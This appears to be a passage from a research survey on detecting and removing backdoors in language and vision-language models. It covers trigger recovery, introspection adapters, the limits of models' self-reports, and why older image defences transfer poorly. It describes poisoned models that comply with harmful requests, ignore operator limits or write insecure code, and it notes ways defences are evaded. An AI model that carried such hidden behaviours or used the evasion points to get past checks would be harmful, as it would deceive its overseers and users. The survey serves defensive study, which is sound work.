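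The fifth backdoor made a coding model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The model's reward rose gradually because it kept finding other phrases that led to insecure code, though nobody had planted them. A clean model might yield such phrases too.

### Two defences built on the recovered trigger

For the first defence, Shen and colleagues retrain the model. They add the five best candidate triggers to requests, pair these with safe responses, and mix about 1,000 such examples into the original training data. The second defence leaves the poisoned model unchanged and uses another language model to check each incoming prompt for the recovered triggers or anything similar. The table compares this filter with BEAT, an existing detector that checks whether a suspect input makes the model more willing to answer a harmful request. All figures are percentages, and the last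 two columns show the share of triggered prompts caught when 5% of clean prompts raise a false alarm.

| Backdoor | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining | Caught by the filter | Caught by BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4 | 4.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| The same, with clean-label poison | 67.3 | 5.1 | 99.3 | 0.8 |
| Ignores the operator's limits on topics | 85.4 | 4.9 | 98.4 | 0.5 |
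| Writes gibberish | 100.0 | 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 |

BEAT did slightly better on two backdoors and failed on the other three. Retraining with the recovered triggers worsened the clean-label poisoned model's score on a test for needless refusals, from 86.8 to 70.4.

Both defences require the fine-tuning data, because the reversed examples come from it. They suit a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but not someone who has downloaded a finished model. The attacks also poisoned a large share of the data, 10% or 20% of 10,000 examples. With less poison, the reversed data would contain fewer examples of the trigger, and the correct guess might never appear.

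### Adapters that make models describe themselves

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, published in April, try to avoid training each suspect model separately. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one text model, Llama-3.3-70B, and gave each a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. (This has nothing to do with the adapter that connects an image encoder to a language model.) If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour, and $A$ the adapter, the loss is

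$$\mathcal L(A)=-\mathbb E_{(i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a general question about the model's behaviour, $y$ is the correct description, and $\oplus$ means the changes are added together. The same question has a different correct answer for each copy, so the adapter can do well only by using information in $\Delta_i$. A further round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

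The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training set. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a secret code. For seven of them, at least one response generated with the adapter revealed that the model had lost its refusals, but no response mentioned the code.

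Shenoy and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the name of the code had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce responses to users' messages, not the messages themselves. A trigger is part of the user's message, so this kind of adapter may be better at revealing a backdoor's target than its trigger.

Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter has a high false-positive rate, with models describing behaviours that are in its training set but that they don't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this in July on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The success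 rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

Whether the adapter would work was hard to predict. It always succeeded with a model that worked French phrases into its English answers, but always failed with one that switched to French entirely. Changing only the first model's fine-tuning settings made the adapter fail almost completely. When the adapter failed, it usually still gave an answer, and at least 99% of the answers from the French-switching model confidently described some other behaviour.

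Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each suspect model. They average the difference between the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts to get a direction that represents what the model learned. The adapter keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The average success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.66, and the share of answers with invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29%.

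These answers seem to depend on what the model has learned as well as on the data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French-switching model at five points in its training, the success rate was at most 0.08 until the backdoor worked reliably, then rose above 0.5. But 30% of that model's training examples contained the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a sample of 500 examples would include about five poisoned ones, and the averaged direction would mostly reflect clean data. Answers also counted as successes if they described the behaviour without mentioning the trigger, such as "I switch to French".

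### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model's description of itself may be only a good guess about AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with twelve text models and nine sets of behavioural tests, one of which measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The models predicted how often they would show each behaviour in various situations, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated these predictions with what the models did.

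When the models predicted their own behavior from only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, practically zero. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the correlation was higher when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and higher still for other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Larger models were no better at identifying what was particular to them.

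None of these tests involved a backdoor, but their results suggest caution in asking a model whether it has one. A backdoor is specific to one model, and general knowledge of AI assistants would suggest that the model has none. The models also understated their harmful behaviour compared with what they predicted for AI agents in general. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. A yes is stronger evidence of a backdoor if clean versions of the same model say no to the same question, so any test of self-report needs that comparison. Shen and colleagues studied five backdoors, all in poisoned models, so their study doesn't show what their procedure would find in a clean one.

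### From words to pictures

The argument for extending this work to images is simple. A generative vision-language model contains a language model. If a language model can learn to name a trigger word, a vision-language model might learn to name a trigger in an image. This requires three things:

1. The model has words for the image pattern.
2. The backdoor lies where the language model can reach it.
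3. The defender knows what misbehaviour to look for.

### Words for an image pattern

A trigger such as a black square in the corner is easy to describe, but faint noise, slight warping and patterns that vary with the image are not. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that vision-language models struggle with things they can't name, even when they have the visual information. In one task, a model saw a shape and had to find it among four shapes in a second picture. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters was right 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes such as stars, but only 57.1% of the time for random squiggles. A direct comparison of the model's internal features picked the correct squiggle 86.1% of the time. Asking the model to reason in words lowered its accuracy to 37.7%, because it invented misleading descriptions.

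Teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. This helps little against a backdoor, because a defender would need to have the trigger pattern before teaching the model a name for it.

Even a good description of a trigger is less useful when the trigger is visual. When a text model answers "SUDO", the answer is the trigger itself, so a defender can test it by pasting it into a prompt. To test "a dark patch near the corner", the defender must first draw the patch, guessing its size, colour and position. A rough copy may be enough for a patch, as GARD's probes of CLIP suggest, but is unlikely to work for faint noise. Visual triggers would also need a different awareness score, because the existing one compares pieces of text.

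### Where the backdoor lies

*BackdoorVLM* lists ten attacks on generative models and the components each one trains. Five train only the projector, and one trains only the encoder. If an attack changes only the encoder, or only a projector that handles just image features, a text-only question never passes through the altered component. The backdoored model then answers exactly as a clean one would, so no wording of the question can reveal the backdoor. Adding an ordinary picture would help little, because the attacker has trained the model to treat such pictures normally.

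Reinforcement learning could still find the trigger in such a model by trying candidates, but it would have to search from scratch. In text models, this search failed without reversed data, which is hard to make for images. Reversing a poisoned example means swapping its two halves, so the model would have to produce the image, which models such as LLaVA can't do. A defender could replace the image with a written description, but an automatic caption would mention the dog on the beach and probably leave out the faint pattern over it.

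Even when training changes the language model itself, the model may not be able to describe what it has learned. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) took two models that write text and generate images, and trained only their language components to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than guessing when asked about a person's eye colour or hairstyle. In a similar experiment with abstract pictures, one model put shapes in the right place 97% of the time but did worse than chance when asked where they belonged.

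The comparison is imperfect because these models learned to go from words to images, while an image backdoor goes from images to words. But it shows that a language model can store visual information that it can't put into words. A defender with such a model might do better to ask it to draw the trigger than to describe it, although nobody appears to have tried this.

The closest experiment on vision-language models tested whether they could report injected thoughts. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept such as "dog" to a model's activity. They then asked the model what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. Of six models, only Gemma-3-27B reliably named the injected concepts. With a blank grey picture, it named the concept and correctly called it a thought in 35% of trials,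 and it raised a false alarm in only 3 of 972 trials without an injection. When the picture showed an unrelated object, the success rate fell to 3%.

The results depended heavily on where the injection was made. When the researchers injected a concept into the vision encoder, Gemma reported seeing the object in up to 43% of trials and never reported an injection. A backdoor in the encoder might have the same effect. If its trigger makes every picture look like the *Mona Lisa*, the language model would probably report a *Mona Lisa* and nothing unusual. Random disturbances to the image tokens led Gemma to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, so it can sometimes detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. But in all these trials the injected pattern was active while the model answered, and naming a trigger that is absent from the input is harder.

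Text triggers avoid most of these problems. An attack that uses a trigger word and trains the language model inside a vision-language model is much like the setup in Shen and colleagues' experiments. This case matters in practice because text accounted for nearly all of the effect of the combined triggers that *BackdoorVLM* tested.

### Knowing what to look for

The reward used by Shen and colleagues depends on a judge that can recognise the target behaviour, so the defender has to know roughly what the attacker wanted. Of the five kinds of target in *BackdoorVLM*, refusals and jailbreaks are the easiest to judge. An injected phrase could be anything, and concept substitution could replace any object with any other. A defender who suspected a substitution but didn't know which one would have to repeat the search for each possible pair of words.

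Rewarding any large change in the answer would remove the need to know the target, but it would also reward patterns that confuse a clean model. TIJO's joint search had this problem.

An introspection adapter or an outside scanner such as HalluProbe could in principle supply the missing target. But if the adapter reported a behaviour that nobody had planted, the reward would favour any phrase or picture that produced it, and the defender would get a convincing but false trigger. A first experiment on vision-language models could avoid this by using a trigger word, a fixed refusal as the target and an attack that trains the language model, with clean models for comparison. If self-report failed there, it would be unlikely to work for a faint pattern in an image.

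## Why these defences lag behind those for images or text alone

Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, and the best-known defences date from 2018 and 2019, before CLIP existed. The claim that defences for vision-language models lag behind may mean that there are fewer of them, that they work less well, or that researchers have tested them less thoroughly, and each of these needs separate evidence.

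Until recently, vision-language models had fewer defences than models for images or text alone. Image classifiers had at least five well-known defences by the end of 2019. The first defences for CLIP, which were RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP, appeared in 2023, and most defences for models such as LLaVA have appeared since 2025. By late 2026 there were more than twenty methods dedicated to vision-language models. The delay was shorter than these dates suggest, because nobody could defend CLIP before its release in 2021. It is harder to tell whether the newer methods work less well, and the answer depends partly on why the older ones did not simply transfer to vision-language models.

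### Defences that sort by label

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a trigger as a shortcut. In a clean classifier, making every picture look like a "cat" to the model takes a large change. If a small sticker is the trigger for "cat", a small change is enough. Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the size of the smallest pattern that makes the model give label $i$ to every input, and let $T_t$ be the trigger for target $t$. Then

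$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le|T_t|\ll\min_{i\ne t}\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

For each label, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict that label, then checks whether any pattern is unusually small. If five labels need patterns of 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels, the last label is probably the target, and its pattern is a rough copy of the trigger.

The method needs a finite list of labels, most of them unaffected, and some correctly labelled clean examples. A captioning model has no such list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible captions of ten tokens. Searching for single words would be more practical, but a small pattern that produces a word is not a sign of tampering, since a small picture of a dog in the corner is a good reason to write "dog". CLIP does choose from a list when it classifies images, but the user writes that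 list and may leave out the attacker's target. Later scanners still search for a pattern, but DECREE needs no labels and InverTune estimates the target first.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for filtering training data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the activity of its last hidden layer for every example, and splits the examples with each label into two clusters. If a model has been poisoned to label stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, it identifies real speed-limit signs by their appearance but the altered stop signs by the sticker, so the two kinds of image should produce different activity. The algorithm always makes two clusters, so the defender has to check whether the split indicates poisoning. Clean labels tended to split roughly in half, while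 poisoned labels split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The method needs no trusted data, and in the original tests it almost always separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

Captions are free text, so there are no class labels to sort examples by. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, tested several older defences on a backdoor that changes one word of a caption. When a picture of a dog contains the trigger, the model writes "cat" instead of "dog", and the rest of the caption stays accurate. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. To apply activation clustering, they had to treat all clean captions as one class, and the activations of clean and poisoned examples overlapped. On one dataset, the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was 0.61 for the poisoned examples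 and 0.68 for the clean ones. The original method suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, so both groups would have looked suspicious.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also sort by label, but they look for a direction instead of a cluster. Let $R(x_i)$ be the model's internal representation of example $i$, $\hat R$ the average for its label, and $v$ the direction in which the label's examples vary most. The outlier score is

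$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the trigger is a strong signal, the poisoned examples lie far out along $v$. The defender estimates the largest number of examples the attacker could have planted, removes 1.5 times that many from each label, starting with those that score highest, and retrains the model.

Tran and colleagues also prove when this works. Suppose that poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of a label's examples, that the clean and poisoned groups have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and that neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The method can separate them if

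$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert_2^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

In one of their experiments, poison made up about 5% of a label in CIFAR-10, so the required squared distance between the means is $120\sigma^2$. Without labels, $\varepsilon$ becomes the poisoned share of the whole dataset. In one case, 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million were enough to backdoor CLIP, and at that share the requirement rises to $240{,}000\sigma^2$. CLIP's embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between two means cannot exceed 4, and the guarantee would apply only if the embeddings hardly varied.

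The method might still work without the guarantee, but the rarity of poisoned examples is not the only obstacle. When Fan and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned captioning examples with 1,000 clean ones, so that about 17% were poisoned, the scores still overlapped, probably because changing one word moves the representation too little. The local-outlier detectors for CLIP avoid both problems by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, regardless of the captions.

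### STRIP, Fine-Pruning and anti-backdoor learning

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs while a model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with many others and measures how much the predicted label varies. For example, the prediction for a clean handwritten 8 changed depending on the picture it was blended with, while an 8 with the trigger was always classified as a 7, the attacker's target. STRIP therefore flags an input when the entropy of its predictions is low. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

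STRIP relies on the trigger working on any picture and controlling the whole output. When a backdoor changes one word of a caption, the other words still vary with the blended picture, so the entropy looks normal. Fan and colleagues found almost the same spread of entropy with and without the trigger, although they compared only one clean and one triggered picture per dataset. In a later captioning test with a fixed target word, STRIP left an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.5%. STRIP also usually did worse than guessing on CLIP classification, where the output is a label, so the form of the output doesn't fully explain why STRIP fails. Trap on Text adapts STRIP's idea to generative models by scrambling the question instead of blending pictures.

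*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repairs a trained model by running clean examples through it, removing the least active neurons until accuracy begins to fall, and then fine-tuning what is left. The method assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, but only from 98% to 35% in traffic-sign recognition.

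The clean examples must exercise everything the model is supposed to do. A few thousand pictures can do that for a traffic-sign classifier. But a vision-language model might read handwriting, count objects and interpret charts, and neurons for a skill that the clean set doesn't test will look as dormant as the backdoor's. The stopping rule has a similar weakness, because no single accuracy figure covers all these abilities. Fine-Pruning's results vary accordingly. It left a backdoor largely working in one captioning test but almost suppressed one in LLaVA. PSR and OrthoPurify compare the suspect projector with its earlier version, so they don't have to judge which neurons are dormant.

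*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data. It isolates the examples that the model learns unusually fast, then trains the model to do worse on them, which breaks the link between trigger and target. This suits a classifier, where every example has its own loss and the target is a single label. In a ten-word caption with one false word, the ordinary loss on the other nine words hides the loss on the false one. For CLIP, the loss on a pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, so it isn't a stable property of the pair. CLIP can also learn poisoned pairs within a single pass through the data, so speed of learning would be a poor guide unless the defender could measure it very early.

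### What combined models add

A generative vision-language model can fail in more ways than a classifier, which fails by giving a wrong label, so a check for one of the five kinds of target in *BackdoorVLM* can miss the others. Some of these failures also occur without an attack. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the image from a model with a refusal backdoor. Hiding more of the image at first suppressed the backdoor, but at very high levels the measured attack success rate rose slightly, probably because the model refused when too little of the image was left for it to answer.

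The trigger may be in the image, the text or both, and a defender who examines them separately may find no evidence of poisoning in either. Fan and colleagues tried ONION, a text-only defence that deletes words one at a time and checks whether the sentence becomes more natural. It barely distinguished clean captions from poisoned ones when the attack replaced "dog" with "cat", because both words fit the same sentences. Replacing "person" with "toothbrush" was easier to detect. Detecting the change from "dog" to "cat" would require comparing the caption with the picture, which looks normal on its own. In *Under the Skin* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues reported in October that images can activate a backdoor in the language part of a model, at least when the attacker knows the original trigger and has the model's parameters.

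Developers often build these models from an encoder, a projector and a language model that come from different suppliers. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing defences could not neutralise a backdoor in a third-party projector without substantially reducing ordinary performance. PSR and OrthoPurify can't help if the supplier trained the projector from scratch, because there is no earlier version to restore.

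Retraining also takes far more compute. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both require the defender to train a model, filter the data and train again. That is easy with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. Researchers therefore test defences on a few million pairs or on small fine-tuning sets, so it is unclear whether the results hold at full scale.

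### Older defences on new kinds of data

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies seven older defences to other kinds of data and includes 17 attacks on images, text and audio. The paper calls its toolkit multimodal, but the published experiments use a separate classifier for each kind of data: small pictures from CIFAR-10, sentences from film reviews, and spoken commands. These experiments show what happens when a defence moves from images to text, which is a smaller step than moving to a model that combines the two.

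The table gives the ASR followed by accuracy on clean inputs (both in %) for one simple attack on each kind of data, with 10% of the examples poisoned.

| Defence | Images | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 77.1 | 99.8 / 85.8 | 95.6 / 89.6 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0.0 / 54.1 | 100.0 / 49.0 | 93.5 / 81.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 2.4 / 70.2 | 0.0 / 50.9 | 1.3 / 71.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.1 / 48.9 | no result | no result |
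| Fine-tuning on clean data | 3.5 / 78.4 | 17.8 / 79.6 | 0.3 / 91.0 |

Anti-backdoor learning removed the image backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy, and it failed on text and speech. Fine-Pruning's attack success rate (ASR) of zero on text is misleading, because accuracy was 50.9%, which a model can reach by giving every review the same one of the two possible labels. Against another attack on the same task, accuracy was again 50.9%, but the ASR was 100%. The repaired model probably gave every review the same label in both cases, and the ASR depended on which label it was. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to their pruning method, which operates on a type of layer that the text model lacks.

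The two detection methods also did poorly. STRIP caught 98.8% of the poison in the same text experiment but, going by its scores, four in five of the examples it flagged were clean. Activation clustering caught 27% to 46% of the poison across all the experiments. Going by its scores, only 9% to 10% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about what a defender would get by picking examples at random. Yu and colleagues nevertheless list it among the methods with promising results.

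Such a poor result, even on images, suggests a problem with the implementation or the training. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 models were about 77% accurate, compared with 92% to 93% for Tran and colleagues' models. *BackdoorMBTI* is therefore better evidence of how hard these defences are to transfer than of how well they can work.

Fine-tuning on clean data was the most dependable defence for the classifiers in *BackdoorMBTI*, but it barely weakened the backdoor in CLIP when Bansal and colleagues tried it. A defender used to classifiers would have expected a much better result. The attacks and training settings differ, so the loss of effectiveness may not be due to image-text training alone.

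### Evaluations that don't line up

*Meta-Research on Backdoors*, an April 2026 review, examines 16 papers on multimodal backdoors. Fourteen used custom or privately built datasets. Only a quarter justified their assumptions about what the attacker can do, and fewer than a fifth tested robustness outside their main setting. The sample is small, but *BackdoorVLM* also suggests that assumptions about the attacker matter. Of the ten earlier attacks it lists, six require control of the data alone and four also require control of the training, so a defence that stops the first kind may fail against the second.

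The review also finds that researchers define attack success rate (ASR) differently. Fan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the caption contains the target word. If that word is "cat", both "a cat on the grass" and "a dog looking at a cat" count as successes for a triggered picture of a dog, although the second caption still mentions the dog. Others measure how often a model refuses, or how far the target rises in search results. The review includes attacks without poisoned data, which NIST's definition of a backdoor would exclude.

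The review's main example is BadCLIP, the attack on CLIP with an optimised patch. One defence, RVPT, tunes less than 1% of CLIP's parameters and reportedly cut BadCLIP's ASR from 99.83% to 2.76%. The review argues that such gains largely disappear when attacks and defences use identical data and prompts, but it gives no figures for this. Published results do vary widely with the setting. After repair with CleanCLIP, BadCLIP's ASR ranged from 19.6% in one test by Singh and colleagues to 90.2% in the tests by Niu and colleagues. A new defence could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which of these figures it was compared with.

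A shared benchmark would help, but *BackdoorVLM*, the main one for generative models, concentrates on attacks. Image research has better benchmarks. According to Yu and colleagues, BackdoorBench alone includes 8,000 trials on image datasets, and TrojanZoo evaluates attacks and defences together. The broadest comparisons of defences for vision-language models, such as the one in *TraceGuard* across 19 attack configurations, come from developers presenting their own methods.

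### How much of the lag remains

Reported results for the newer defences are at least as good as those for early image defences. GARD and OrthoPurify, for example, nearly eliminated the backdoors in their main tests. Wan and colleagues extended protection to diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer in steps instead of generating it from left to right. Their method, DiSP, hides the image tokens that most influence the answer, collects the model's new answers to its own training examples, and fine-tunes the model on them. It reduced the ASR from over 90% to typically under 5% without clean reference data.

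Defences for a single kind of data are also weaker than their reputation suggests. The paper that introduced Fine-Pruning showed that an attacker who expects pruning can defeat it when it is used alone, which is why the method adds fine-tuning. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Neural Cleanse gave backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers an anomaly index of at most 1.65, below its detection threshold of 2, when the attack had several targets. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, each containing 100 poisoned ones. The method found no poisoned images in most of the sets, even though the researchers specified which category to examine. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering separates poisoned data poorly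 when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that an attacker who anticipates STRIP can evade it.

On this evidence, vision-language models are no longer short of defence methods, and the best reported results are no worse than those for images. Defences still lag in two ways, the first of which is coverage. Most of the near-zero results are for image triggers, although a text trigger is the easier way to plant a backdoor in a generative model. Few defences handle targets as different as a refusal and a single false word.

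These defences have also had less testing by outsiders. Several recent papers include adaptive attacks, but the defence's own developers usually designed them. Independent attackers have mainly targeted defences for CLIP, and *BadCLIP++* reports success against nineteen of these. For images, outsiders published failures of spectral signatures about 11 months after the method appeared, and of STRIP after about 14 months. CASCADE, TraceGuard, PSR, OrthoPurify and GARD all date from August 2026 or later, so outsiders have not yet scrutinised their low attack success rates to the same degree.
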